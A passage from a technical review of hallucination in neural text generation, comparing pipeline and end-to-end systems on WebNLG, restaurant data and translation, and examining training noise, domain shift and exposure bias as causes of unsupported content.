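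Two of the researchers then read the outputs for 75 inputs without knowing which system had produced them. They saw the order and sentence division that each pipeline had chosen, and a fake structure accompanied the other texts so that the pipelines would not stand out. The table gives their results in per cent, with BLEU multiplied by 100:

| System | BLEU, seen domains | BLEU, unseen domains | Texts that say more than the input | Texts that express every triple |
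|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end GRU | 57.2 | 6.3 | 41 | 47 |
| End-to-end transformer | 50.8 | 5.9 | 53 | 39 |
| GRU pipeline | 55.8 | 38.6 | 1 | 67 |
| Transformer pipeline | 56.4 | 38.9 | 8 | 68 |
| Pipeline of most frequent choices | 44.8 | 41.1 | 1 | 75 |
| Melbourne | 54.5 | 33.3 | 19 | 73 |
| UPF-FORGe | 40.9 | 35.7 | 0 | 91 |
| Human writers | | | 12 | 99 |

On seen domains, the end-to-end GRU has the highest BLEU score of all, so BLEU gives little reason to prefer a pipeline. On unseen domains, both end-to-end networks fall behind the pipelines and lose nearly all their overlap with the references. The difference in additions is just as large. With 75 texts per system, the percentages correspond to 31 and 40 end-to-end texts with additions, against 1 and 6 from the neural pipelines. The human writers had 9, so it is unclear whether the transformer pipeline did better than they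 did.

Both designs omitted facts more often than they added them. The GRU pipeline still had every triple for 77 per cent of the inputs after the ordering step, 73 per cent after the sentence division and 67 per cent in the finished text. Most of its losses therefore happened in the ordering step.

The pipelines probably omit many facts and add few because of how their steps are connected. If the ordering network outputs a predicate that isn't in the input, the program has no triple to look up. The network can therefore omit or repeat a fact more easily than add an unsupported one. The later step that chooses the words can still introduce an unsupported phrase, as with the content plan for basketball reports.

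A pipeline could provide this protection without neural networks. The "most frequent choices" pipeline looks up the most common order, sentence division and template for each group of predicates in the training data, and skips a triple if it finds no template for it. Its texts had as few additions as the GRU pipeline's and expressed every triple somewhat more often.

### Ace Wilder

One test input from an unseen domain describes a Swedish singer:

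`(Ace Wilder, background, solo singer)`

`(Ace Wilder, birthPlace, Sweden)`

`(Ace Wilder, birthYear, 1982)`

`(Ace Wilder, occupation, songwriter)`

The GRU pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter." The transformer pipeline produced nearly the same sentence in slightly worse English. Both texts are true to the input but leave out her birth year and her background as a solo singer, the two facts whose predicates do not occur in the training data. Most likely the ordering networks dropped these predicates at the start because they had never had to produce them.

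The end-to-end transformer generated "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." None of this comes from the input, but See was a real test pilot and astronaut who was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis. The sentence is an unusually clear example of text that is factual but unfaithful. Astronauts are one of the training domains, so the network probably reproduced what it had learned about See there. The end-to-end GRU's output also began with a test pilot, gave two birthplaces for him, and ended with "The construction of the city is produced in Mandesh."

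A reader would notice at once that neither text is about Ace Wilder. In that respect, these errors are less dangerous than an invented price range for Cotto, which looks plausible.

The pipelines fill the subject slot in a template with a name from the input, so they could have wrongly called Ace Wilder a test pilot but could hardly have replaced her with Elliot See.

### What else differed

The gaps for names also weaken the comparison. Castro Ferreira and colleagues' network for references was right for only 7 per cent of mentions in unseen domains, so when the network had never seen a name, the pipeline copied it from the input. Special rules handled dates and numbers. The end-to-end networks had no such help and had to spell out every name.

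Melbourne, a system from the first WebNLG challenge in 2017, gives some idea of how much this matters. Its encoder-decoder network turned the triples into a template in one step, without separate ordering or sentence division, and a program then filled in the names. Researchers disagree about whether to call it end-to-end. Its BLEU score for unseen domains was 33.3, much closer to the pipelines' scores than to those of the end-to-end networks, and 19 per cent of its texts had additions. So part of the pipelines' advantage probably came from how they handled names. Melbourne's rate of additions was still well above the pipelines' 1 and 8 per cent, although it differed from them in other ways too.

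The pipelines also learned from more information, because their training data included annotations of the intermediate steps. Castro Ferreira and colleagues describe this as added supervision. A developer who has only pairs of data and text would have to produce such annotations before repeating the experiment.

The hand analysis covered only 75 inputs, and the published counts do not separate seen from unseen domains. The inputs covered each combination of domain and size, so if they were spread evenly, 25 came from unseen domains. Even if the end-to-end GRU had added something to all 25 of those texts, at least 6 of its 31 faulty texts would concern familiar domains. For the transformer, it would be at least 15 of 40. In that case, unfamiliar input would not fully explain the faults. The two annotators agreed very well about the input triples, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where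 1 is perfect agreement.

Crowd workers' ratings were less conclusive. They rated how clearly the texts for 223 inputs expressed the data, on a scale from 1 to 7. In unseen domains the GRU pipeline scored 4.67 and the end-to-end GRU 3.03. The transformer pipeline scored 3.64 and the end-to-end transformer 3.81, but this difference was not significant. Perhaps the raters minded the transformer pipeline's omissions as much as the end-to-end transformer's invented content.

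UPF-FORGe, which is related to the grammar-based FORGE1 from the restaurant challenge, was the most accurate program, with no additions and the fewest omissions. But its developers wrote rules for all 15 domains, so it had no unseen domains. On the seen domains, raters gave both neural pipelines slightly higher scores than UPF-FORGe.

### A planner that cannot invent

*Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) combines rules with a neural network. A hand-programmed planner orders the facts, divides them into sentences and sets the direction of each relation. A network with a copying mechanism then turns each sentence plan into words.

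The planner lists every possible plan. Two facts about the same person already allow 12, a sample input with four facts has 1,295, and one with five has 9,460. Each plan contains every input triple exactly once, so no plan can omit or invent a fact. The program picks the plan with the highest product of four probabilities, which it estimates from the training texts:

score = p(direction of each relation) · p(number of reversed relations) · p(facts per sentence) · p(sequence of relations)

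For example, the WebNLG writers express the relation "manager" with a form of "is managed by" in 68 per cent of cases, so plans that use this direction get a higher first factor. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), a follow-up, calls the planning stage "completely verifiable". But listing every plan is practical only for small inputs, such as WebNLG's seven triples, and would be infeasible for the data from a basketball game.

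For comparison, Moryossef and colleagues built an end-to-end network with copying and a mechanism that tracks which facts the text has already covered. This was a stronger opponent than the plain networks in the five-step comparison. One of the researchers then checked the texts for 139 inputs from seen domains, without knowing which system had written which:

| Facts | Planner and network | End-to-end network |
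|---|---|---|
| Expressed correctly | 417 | 360 |
| Omitted | 6 | 41 |
| Expressed with the wrong meaning | 17 | 39 |
| Repeated or invented | 3 | 29 |

The first three rows add up to the 440 facts in the inputs. The last row counts both inventions and repetitions, and repetitions are not unsupported content. The planned system therefore produced at most 20 pieces of unsupported content, and the end-to-end system at most 68. The two systems had almost the same BLEU scores over the whole test set (47.4 and 46.5), and crowd workers found their texts equally fluent.

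A correct plan does not guarantee a correct sentence. In sample texts from lower-ranked plans, the network wrote that "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders", reversing a relation that the plan had in the right direction. It also kept all the planned names in only 66.7 per cent of sentences in unseen domains, compared with 98.9 per cent in seen ones. Moryossef and colleagues consider the seen domains more relevant because developers of a real product could collect a few example sentences for each relation. That is reasonable for a restaurant guide with eight attributes, but harder for a database that keeps growing.

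They did not check UPF-FORGe by hand because they considered it "fully faithful by design". The later analysis of 75 inputs supports this claim for additions, but 9 per cent of the system's texts did not express every triple, so a check was worthwhile, as it was for the basketball template.

### The reply from pretraining

The end-to-end networks in these studies were trained almost entirely on WebNLG's texts. Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020) saw this as a gap in the case for pipelines. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, they asked whether an end-to-end network would do better if it were first trained on large amounts of general text.

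Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, tested this with T5, the pretrained network that SEA-GUIDE later used. They wrote the triples out as a string and trained T5 on WebNLG for at most 5,000 steps, with no plan, no placeholders and no reranker. Their strongest opponent was DualEnc, which uses one network to order the triples and another to write the text:

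| System | BLEU, seen | BLEU, unseen | Accurate, seen (%) | Accurate, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualEnc | 63.4 | 36.7 | 89.2 | 66 |
| T5, large version | 63.9 | 52.8 | 92.0 | 90.0 |

T5 was about level with DualEnc on familiar domains and far ahead on unfamiliar ones. The five-step transformer pipeline scored 38.9 on unfamiliar domains, nearly as far behind T5 as DualEnc was. Size also mattered. The smallest T5, with 60 million adjustable weights, scored 38.8 on unfamiliar domains, and the next size up, with 220 million, scored 49.4.

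This reversed the previous year's result but did not isolate the effect of the intermediate steps any better. In 2019 the pipelines had extra annotations and help with names, whereas this time the end-to-end network had been trained on a large part of the web and the pipeline had not.

The accuracy figures also don't reliably measure additions. Raters answered yes or no to whether a text conveyed the same information as the reference texts, so omissions, additions and garbled phrases all counted alike. When the input contained an unfamiliar predicate, DualEnc often produced garbled text such as "Andra singer is rhythm and blues" rather than a convincing false statement. The raters also saw the references but not the triples. In the earlier hand analysis, 12 per cent of WebNLG's human texts contained information that was not in the input, so a rater could easily have accepted an addition that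 also appeared in a reference.

Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, also got high BLEU scores from T5. They then trained such networks on shuffled inputs that listed the names and relations without showing which belonged together, and the networks still did well. They suggest that the networks had seen similar facts in pretraining or in the WebNLG training data. If the input contains a person, a city and the word "birthplace", a network that has already learned where that person was born can write the right sentence without the triple.

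Facts that a network learned in pretraining are useful as long as they match the database. If the database is private, or newer than the network, the network could write a fact it learned in pretraining in place of the one in the input. WebNLG's facts come from Wikipedia, so results on this data probably overstate how well pretrained networks perform in general.

Harkous and colleagues trained GPT-2, another pretrained network, to write the texts and then added a reranker. They made training examples for the reranker by automatically damaging correct texts, for instance by deleting a sentence, inserting one from another text or swapping a value. Crowd workers judged the system's texts more accurate than those of the best earlier systems on all four datasets, by margins between 5.3 and 40 per cent. As in the restaurant challenge, a separate check on the finished sentence was evidently still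 useful, even with a pretrained network.

### The 2020 challenge

A second WebNLG challenge in 2020 provides better evidence on unsupported content, because its raters judged additions separately. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent et al., 2020) reports results for 14 English entries, two versions of the FORGe rule system as baselines, and the human reference texts. For 178 inputs, three raters saw the triples and each text, and rated several statements on a slider from 0 to 100. Three of the statements measured relevance (the text describes only relations in the data), coverage (it leaves nothing out) and correctness (it names the right subjects and objects). Low scores correspond roughly to additions, omissions and wrong values, respectively.

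The table shows some of the entries, with BLEU for the whole test set and relevance for seen and unseen domains:

| Entry | Design | BLEU | Relevance, seen | Relevance, unseen | Correctness, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI | Planner and T5 | 54.0 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| OSU | T5 with reranker | 53.5 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| bt5 | T5 | 51.7 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 92.9 |
| FBConvAI | BART | 52.7 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
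| RALI | Hand-written templates | 40.3 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| DANGNT-SGU | Templates from training texts | 40.7 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 93.1 |
| FORGe 2020 | Grammar rules | 40.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| NILC | BART | 32.0 | 96.3 | 73.6 | 65.9 |
| ORANGE-NLG | BART | 38.4 | 93.7 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| UPC-POE | Transformer without pretraining | 39.1 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 67.6 |
| Human writers | | | 94.1 | 93.4 | 94.2 |

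The improvement that Kale and Rastogi reported was real and extended to unsupported content. Over the whole test set, all six entries that used T5 were in the top group for relevance and did not differ significantly from the human texts. In unseen domains, bt5 was as good as the template systems, although it used no plan or rules. An end-to-end network that wrote about a test pilot instead of Ace Wilder would have scored far lower.

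Pretraining alone did not keep relevance high in unseen domains, however. NILC, which trained BART on the WebNLG data, had the highest relevance score of any entry in seen domains but fell by more than 22 points in unseen ones. ORANGE-NLG, which used BART with additional pretraining on Wikipedia sentences, did slightly worse. Both had lower relevance in unseen domains than UPC-POE, which did not use a pretrained network. FBConvAI also used BART but had no such drop, so BART alone does not explain the other two systems' losses. FBConvAI's developers had added further pretraining and hand-picked wordings for the relations, but nobody tested which of these made the difference.

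BLEU was again misleading about the rule systems. The two template entries scored about 13 points below Amazon AI in BLEU but within a point of it for relevance. For individual texts, BLEU and relevance correlated at only 0.28. The problem persists with newer networks. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lists a text by GPT-5-mini, "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria", which conveys the input but shares little wording with any reference.

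The slider scores are too coarse to show which system hallucinates least. The organisers expected no hallucinations from the FORGe baseline, yet it averaged 93.8 for relevance, and the human texts averaged 94.4. An average of about 95 therefore seems to be the highest these raters would give, and a system with additions in 1 per cent of its texts might score about the same as one with additions in 5 per cent. The organisers also identified 21 raters who were not trying and often gave the same score for everything. These raters had submitted about a quarter of the English ratings, which the organisers replaced or discarded. The organisers also caution that WebNLG's vocabulary is fairly limited and that its writers express each relation in much the same way every time.

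Amazon AI still used an intermediate step. It took its planner from DualEnc, which T5 had just beaten, and used T5 for the second step. The combination had the highest BLEU score and was in the top group for every human criterion. But its lead over bt5 for relevance in unseen domains was only half a point, and another entry with a planner and T5 scored only 81.7 for coverage in seen domains. *Plan-then-Generate* (2021) also added an explicit plan to a pretrained network and scored better on WebNLG than earlier pretrained systems. So planning could still help a strong network, but there is no sign in the human scores that it reduced additions much further.

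### A pipeline of pretrained networks

*Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation* (Kasner and Dušek, 2022) compares versions of a system with different numbers of steps, where every step uses a pretrained network. The system never trains on WebNLG or the restaurant data, so it can't learn to imitate the way those texts add information missing from the input. For example, the human reference for the restaurant Wildwood ends with "They love kids", which the input does not mention.

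The system first uses a hand-written template to turn each fact into a short sentence, such as "Allen Forrest is a solo singer" and "Allen Forrest performs Pop music". One network puts the sentences in order, and a second decides which to combine. A third rewrites the result as a paragraph that describes Forrest as "a solo singer who performs Pop music" and starts the next sentence with "He".

Kasner and Dušek built their training data from the opening paragraphs of 934,000 Wikipedia articles. They used existing networks to split the paragraphs into simple sentences and replace the pronouns with names, then trained their own networks to do the reverse. In a filtered version, they kept only the 714,000 paragraphs that a classifier labelled as having the same meaning as their simple sentences.

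In the one-step version, the last network does all the ordering and combining itself. It has the same design and learns to produce the same paragraphs, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one from 2019. The one-step version still starts from template sentences, though, so it is not end-to-end in the full sense. Kasner and Dušek counted the errors in 100 outputs by hand:

| Data and version | Invented facts | Wrongly merged facts | Omissions | Repetitions |
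|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, one step | 28 | 27 | 6 | 10 |
| WebNLG, three steps | 3 | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| WebNLG, one step, filtered | 8 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| WebNLG, three steps, filtered | 2 | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| Restaurants, one step | 17 | 0 | 1 | 79 |
| Restaurants, three steps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restaurants, one step, filtered | 11 | 2 | 1 | 41 |
| Restaurants, three steps, filtered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

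On the restaurant data, splitting generation into separate steps removed nearly all content errors. A two-step version, in which the last network also combines the facts, did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from ordering the facts beforehand. On WebNLG, the three-step version reduced invented facts from 28 to 3, but filtering the training data reduced them to 8 without any extra steps.

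The WebNLG result is less impressive when wrongly merged facts are counted too. If one sentence says that someone was born in a city and the next gives the person's job, the network may write that the person worked in that city. The input doesn't support this, and Kasner and Dušek call such errors the main obstacle to factual consistency. They count them separately from hallucinations, but both mislead the reader. Together, inventions and wrong mergers fall only from 55 to 42 with three steps, and from 48 to 39 with filtered data. Wrong mergers are mostly absent from restaurant descriptions because every fact there is about the restaurant.

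The templates also required some of the manual work that end-to-end generators were meant to avoid. Kasner and Dušek wrote only 8 for the restaurant data but 354 for WebNLG, including templates for the relations in the unseen domains. Like UPF-FORGe, their system therefore had a phrase for every relation in its input, so the last network would have received Ace Wilder's birth year as a complete sentence.

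## Causes: training data, decoding and unfamiliar input

A generator can make unsupported statements because of the texts it was trained on, inputs unlike those texts, or the way its decoder builds each sentence on the words it has already generated. A lack of pipeline steps is not necessarily the cause, since Kasner and Dušek's filter removed most of the invented facts on WebNLG without adding any steps.

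### What noise does to the probabilities

Semantic noise is a mismatch between an input and its reference text in the training data. To see its effect, take some invented figures. Suppose that 100 training inputs have no price slot, but 40 of their reference texts mention a price anyway. If *q* is the probability that the network gives to mentioning a price, training maximises

40 · log q + 60 · log(1 − q)

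The maximum is where 40/q = 60/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.4. A network that assigns a probability of 0.4 to an unsupported price therefore fits its training data as well as possible. More data with the same noise would only bring that probability closer to 0.4.

How often the invented price appears in the output depends on decoding. If the program samples from the probabilities, 40 per cent of its texts will contain the price. If it always takes the more likely of the two options, none will. If the noise were 60 per cent, however, always taking the more likely option would put a price in every text. A reranker choosing from 20 independent samples would almost always have at least one without a price, since the chance that all 20 mention one is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million.

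A writer can mention a price in many ways but can omit it in only one. Suppose the input includes a price and 70 per cent of the references mention it, divided equally among four phrasings. Each phrasing then has a probability of 0.175, while omission has 0.3. Other things being equal, a decoder that searches for the single most likely text will omit the price, although most writers included it. If the input has no price but 40 per cent of the references mention one, each phrasing has a probability of 0.1 and omission has 0.6. Such a decoder should therefore turn noise into omissions more readily than into additions.

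### Cleaning the restaurant data

Dušek and colleagues tested the effect of noise by correcting the restaurant data and retraining TGEN with its design unchanged. They kept the crowd workers' texts and used their matching script to rewrite the inputs. For example, one input described Cotto with seven slots, including English food and a riverside location. One worker had written "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop with one-star located near The Portland Arms", which mentions neither the food nor the area, so the script deleted both from the input for that text. Another worker had written that Cotto was in the city centre, so the script changed the area in that text's input to match.

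They also made two partly corrected versions, one for omissions in the texts and one for additions. The table gives errors as percentages of the slots in the original test set:

| Training data | Reranker | Additions | Omissions | Wrong values | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| Original | Yes | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 |
| Fully cleaned | No | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
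| Fully cleaned | Yes | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Only omissions corrected | No | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 |
| Only omissions corrected | Yes | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Only additions corrected | No | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 |
| Only additions corrected | Yes | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 3.09 |

Full cleaning cut the slot error rate by 94 per cent without the reranker and by 97 per cent with it. A system trained on clean data without a reranker also did better than one trained on noisy data with a reranker. The same script cleaned the data and counted the errors, but a blind check by hand agreed with it. In 100 texts from each version with the reranker, Dušek and colleagues found 22 omissions after training on the original data, 23 after correcting only the additions, and none after full cleaning.

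That last result reflects how few additions there were to remove from the output, even though a fifth of the training texts contain invented details. The test set has about 4,350 slots, so 0.06 per cent is about three of them. As in the challenge itself, the long test inputs left little room for invention. Correcting the additions removed nearly all the unsupported content that the script could find, but this barely changed the total, which consisted of omissions.

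The large improvement from full cleaning thus came from fewer omissions. Without the reranker, additions rose from about three slots to nine, and wrong values from five to nine. These counts are too small to show that clean data makes the model invent content, but they don't support the idea that cleaning stopped it.

The cleaned test set, whose inputs are more varied, is more informative about additions. Without the reranker, additions accounted for 0.34 per cent of slots in this set after training on the original data. The rate fell to 0.02 per cent with only the additions in the training data corrected, and rose to 0.43 per cent with only the omissions corrected. Additions in the training texts therefore seem to produce additions in the output, although both are a small part of this dataset's problem.

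Besides making the training data more accurate, cleaning raised the number of distinct inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, because texts that had shared one input now often had different ones. Dušek and colleagues attribute the gain to accuracy, since it also appears on the more varied test set. This does not fully rule out variety as a cause, because the more accurate training data was also the more varied in both tests. Clean data was not enough for every network, as the SC-LSTM's error rate fell only from 31.51 to 29.37 per cent.

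Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, got a similar result without hand-written patterns. They trained a network to extract the slot values from a text, repeatedly retrained it on the 40 per cent of its answers with the highest confidence, and then used it to rewrite all the inputs. For example, one text described a pub as family-friendly while its input had `familyFriendly[no]`, and the network changed the value to "yes".

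A plain encoder-decoder network trained on the rewritten data got 94 per cent of texts exactly right, compared with 44 per cent before. Crowd workers judged 100 texts and found that omissions had fallen from 50.65 to 3.36 per cent, but additions only from 4.03 to 2.69 per cent, a difference of about one text in a sample of that size.

The rewriting may explain why additions hardly fell. When workers compared the original pairs, they found that the text omitted slots in 24 per cent of them and added nothing in any. After the rewriting, 5 per cent of the texts contained something that the new input lacked, because the network had failed to detect it. The zero for the original pairs is hard to reconcile with the additions that the organisers had found in their own sample. Whether or not that zero is accurate, the paper's evidence mostly concerns omissions, despite its title.

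### Reference texts with facts from elsewhere

Studying additions requires data whose references contain a lot of information that the input lacks. One such dataset is WikiBio, which pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the opening of each article. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti et al., 2021) shows the entry for the cyclist Kian Emadi. The box gives his name, discipline, role and teams, while the reference text also gives his date of birth and calls him British. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) cites a count in which 62 per cent of WikiBio's references are divergent, meaning that they add information in this way.

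Patterns for eight attributes cannot fix these inputs, and cutting unsupported phrases from the texts can leave broken sentences. Filippova instead left every pair unchanged and tagged the input with one of five noise levels, so the network could learn to associate invented details with the tags for higher noise. When generating text, the program always used the tag for the lowest noise level.

She estimated the noise in two ways. The simpler one is the share of words in the text that do not occur in the input:

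noise = 1 − (words in both) / (words in the text)

The other method compares two networks of the same design, only one of which receives the input. Suppose a text describes a French writer and the input box lists the profession but not the nationality. After "is a", the network with the box gives most of its probability to "writer" and little to "French". The network without the box spreads its probability over common continuations, so it gives "French" a higher probability. A word counts as noise if the network with the box predicts a different word and gives the actual word a lower probability than the network without the box does.

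Raters judged the outputs for 200 inputs:

| Version of the same network | Faithful (%) | Faithful or mostly faithful (%) | Table cells expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51 | 67 | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76 | 82 | 4.3 |
| Tags from the two networks | 66 | 80 | 4.5 |

This is better evidence than the restaurant data that noise causes unsupported content, because the network and the training pairs stayed the same and only the tag differed. With the second kind of tag, the texts became more faithful without becoming less informative, so the improvement didn't come only from writing less. But nearly a fifth of the texts from the tagged versions were still not even mostly faithful. Errors in the noise estimate may explain some of these failures, and some must have other causes.

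Filippova also tried training only on the cleanest fifth of the pairs. On an automatic measure that compares a text with both table and reference, precision was 76.3 per cent, hardly above the 75.9 for the full data, while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Filtering has a drawback when most of the data is noisy, because it leaves little to train on. It was more practical for Kasner and Dušek because their filter kept about three quarters of their paragraphs.

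A single tag for a whole text can't show which parts are correct. Rebuffel and colleagues point out that Emadi's text might receive a noise score of 80 per cent, even though his name and sport are correct. They label individual words instead, and train a decoder with three parallel branches, for supported content, unsupported content and fluency. During generation, the developer can set the weight of the unsupported branch to zero. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) returns to tags because training a network with reference texts as the good examples still left some hallucinations in the outputs. The reference texts contained hallucinations themselves.

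ToTTo pairs Wikipedia tables with sentences that annotators had reviewed and corrected. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, its creators, Parikh and colleagues, found that networks still hallucinated when the data contained very little divergence.

### Adding noise on purpose

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained the same transformer on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, with and without 21,000 mismatched pairs from another collection. They then translated 21 German sentences from that second collection, none of which were in the training data of the versions described here.

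The network trained without added noise produced no hallucinations. With random mismatches, it hallucinated on 7 of the 21 sentences. In another version of the training data, 21 English sentences appeared a thousand times each, every time with a different, unrelated German source. The network trained on that version hallucinated on 9 sentences, and 8 of its translations were exact copies of a training text. It translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future as one about a football player who had never experienced such a victory.

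On an ordinary test set, however, the noise barely changed the BLEU score, which was 33.65 without noise, 33.75 with random mismatches and 33.26 with the repeated sentences. The damage was concentrated on inputs that resembled the noisy examples, so a developer who tests only on typical inputs could easily miss it.

Noise can also multiply when one network generates the training texts for another. When the network trained without added noise translated its own training set, an automatic count of suspect sentences rose from 41 in the human translations to 120 in its own. For the network trained with the repeated-sentence noise, the count was 688.

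### Translating outside the training domain

The clearest evidence about unfamiliar input also comes from translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared neural networks with older, statistical phrase-based systems. A phrase-based system cuts the source sentence into short phrases, looks up their translations in a table learned from data, and arranges them. It has to account for every source word, and it copies any word that isn't in the table into the output untranslated. In this respect it resembles a pipeline more than an end-to-end generator.

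Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds on German–English texts from five domains and tested every system on all five. Inside their own domains, the two kinds were about equally good. Outside, the neural systems were usually worse, sometimes by a lot. Those trained on medical texts had BLEU scores of 39.4 (neural) and 43.5 (phrase-based) on medical texts, but 3.9 and 10.2 on legal ones. The scores do not show how different the failures were. These are translations of "Schaue um dich herum", a line from a film subtitle that means "Look around you":

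| Trained on | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Computing | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

A reader who doesn't know German can tell that "In order to implement dich Schaue" is a faulty translation, but has no reason to doubt "Take heed of your own souls."

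Two years later, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison with a transformer. The transformer had caught up with the phrase-based system in BLEU, averaging 11.7 against 11.8 outside the medical domain. But in a blind check of 100 sentences per domain, 35 per cent of its translations outside the medical domain were hallucinations, compared with 4 per cent of the phrase-based system's. On medical texts the rates were 2 and 1 per cent. A transformer trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 BLEU on the four non-medical ones, so those texts were not simply harder to translate.

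The gap between 35 and 4 per cent partly reflects how Müller and colleagues defined hallucination. They counted a translation only if it was inadequate and at least partly fluent, which excluded the phrase-based system's unintelligible output. Outside the medical domain, they judged 57 per cent of that system's translations inadequate, against 84 per cent of the network's. Accounting for every source word made the phrase-based system more accurate, but mainly it made the system's failures visible.

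According to Müller and colleagues, the difference arises because nothing forces a neural decoder to cover the source. If the encoder's vectors for an unfamiliar sentence are unlike any in training, the decoder can in effect ignore them and write something typical of its training domain. The end-to-end transformer that wrote about a test pilot instead of Ace Wilder probably failed in the same way.

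### One extra word

A very small change can make an input unfamiliar. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, usually cited as Lee et al.) tested whether inserting one extra word could make a network hallucinate on a sentence it had translated well. An online summary, *Hallucination*, reports that such a word existed for 73 per cent of test sentences when a recurrent network took the most likely word at each step, and for 48 per cent with beam search. For a small transformer, the figure was about 15 per cent. Because the search tried hundreds of insertions, these figures measure how easily hallucinations can be provoked, not how often users encounter them. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations* (2023) notes that hallucinations are infrequent in translations of natural text.

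Raunak and colleagues found that adding a word to a sentence is more likely to cause a hallucination if the network has memorised that sentence. They trained ten networks on different random parts of the data and measured how much better each sentence was translated when it had been in the training set. A large difference means that the network had memorised the sentence rather than learned to translate it. They then put different common words, one at a time, in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others. At least one word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the others. With a cruder measure of memorisation, whether the network reproduced the whole translation exactly, the counts were 8 and 4.

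For memorised sentences, attention also followed a more fixed pattern, with more weight on the last source word. This is consistent with the network matching the whole input to a memorised output, which fails when the input changes slightly. Agarwal and colleagues tried several remedies, and the one that worked was including altered sentences in the training data. Variety in the training inputs therefore matters as well as accuracy, so it is harder to tell which of the two helped TGEN.

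### Exposure bias and habitual phrases

During training, the earlier words that a decoder relies on always come from the human writer. During use, they come from the decoder itself and may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If *y* is the reference text and *ŷ* the decoder's own output, then

in training: p(y_t | y₁, …, y_t₋₁, x)

in use: p(ŷ_t | ŷ₁, …, ŷ_t₋₁, x)

In training, the earlier words reliably predict the next one, often better than the input does. Once the text reads "with a low price", the word "range" is nearly certain, whatever the slots contain. Training never exposes the network to its own mistakes, so it has little opportunity to learn how to continue after one.

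Habitual phrases, such as the "home crowd" in the report on the Rockets, make this worse. Dušek and colleagues mention that studies of captions, translation and sports reports often attribute hallucination to models memorizing which words go together. They suggest that the restaurant data could equally teach a model to leave out a slot. Filippova's noise estimate uses the same effect by looking for words that are easier to predict without the input than with it.

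Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination. They first trained a transformer in the usual way on German–English medical texts, then continued with minimum risk training, in which the network learns from its own outputs. For each source sentence *x* it samples four translations, and training minimises

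risk = Σ p(ŷ | x) · (1 − BLEU(ŷ, y))

The sum covers the four samples, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Training therefore raises the probability of the network's translations that are closest to the human one.

Outside the medical domain, the additional training reduced hallucinations from 35 to 29 per cent in one version of the network and from 33 to 26 per cent in another, in samples of 500 translations each. Both reductions were statistically significant. Given "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), the network produced "Do not pass it" after the usual training and "We have found it" after the additional training. Within the medical domain, the hallucination rate was already 1 or 2 per cent with the usual training.

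Wang and Sennrich also compared the probability of each correct translation with that of a random medical sentence of the same length. After the usual training, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words, and after that the two were about equally likely. If a translation starts wrongly, the later words do little to lower its score. Minimum risk training widened the gap at those later positions.

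This has an odd consequence for beam search. A wider beam is more likely to keep a bad start long enough for its later words to catch up:

| Partial translations kept | Usual training, hallucinations (%) | With minimum risk training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 24 |
| 4 | 33 | 26 |
| 50 | 39 | 32 |

With TGEN's reranker, by contrast, more candidates had meant fewer errors. A wider beam helps if something other than probability makes the final choice.

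Exposure bias is evidently a smaller cause than the others, at least in these tests. Minimum risk training removed about a fifth of the hallucinations, whereas the noise tags on WikiBio removed between a third and a half of the texts that were not fully faithful. These figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks and definitions differ. The first figure may also overstate the effect of exposure bias, because the additional training rewards good whole sentences as well as exposing the network to its own words. The translation experiments concern outputs with almost no relation to the source, so they are more relevant to the test pilot than to Cotto's low price range, which appeared in an otherwise sensible text from a familiar domain.

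### What intermediate steps change

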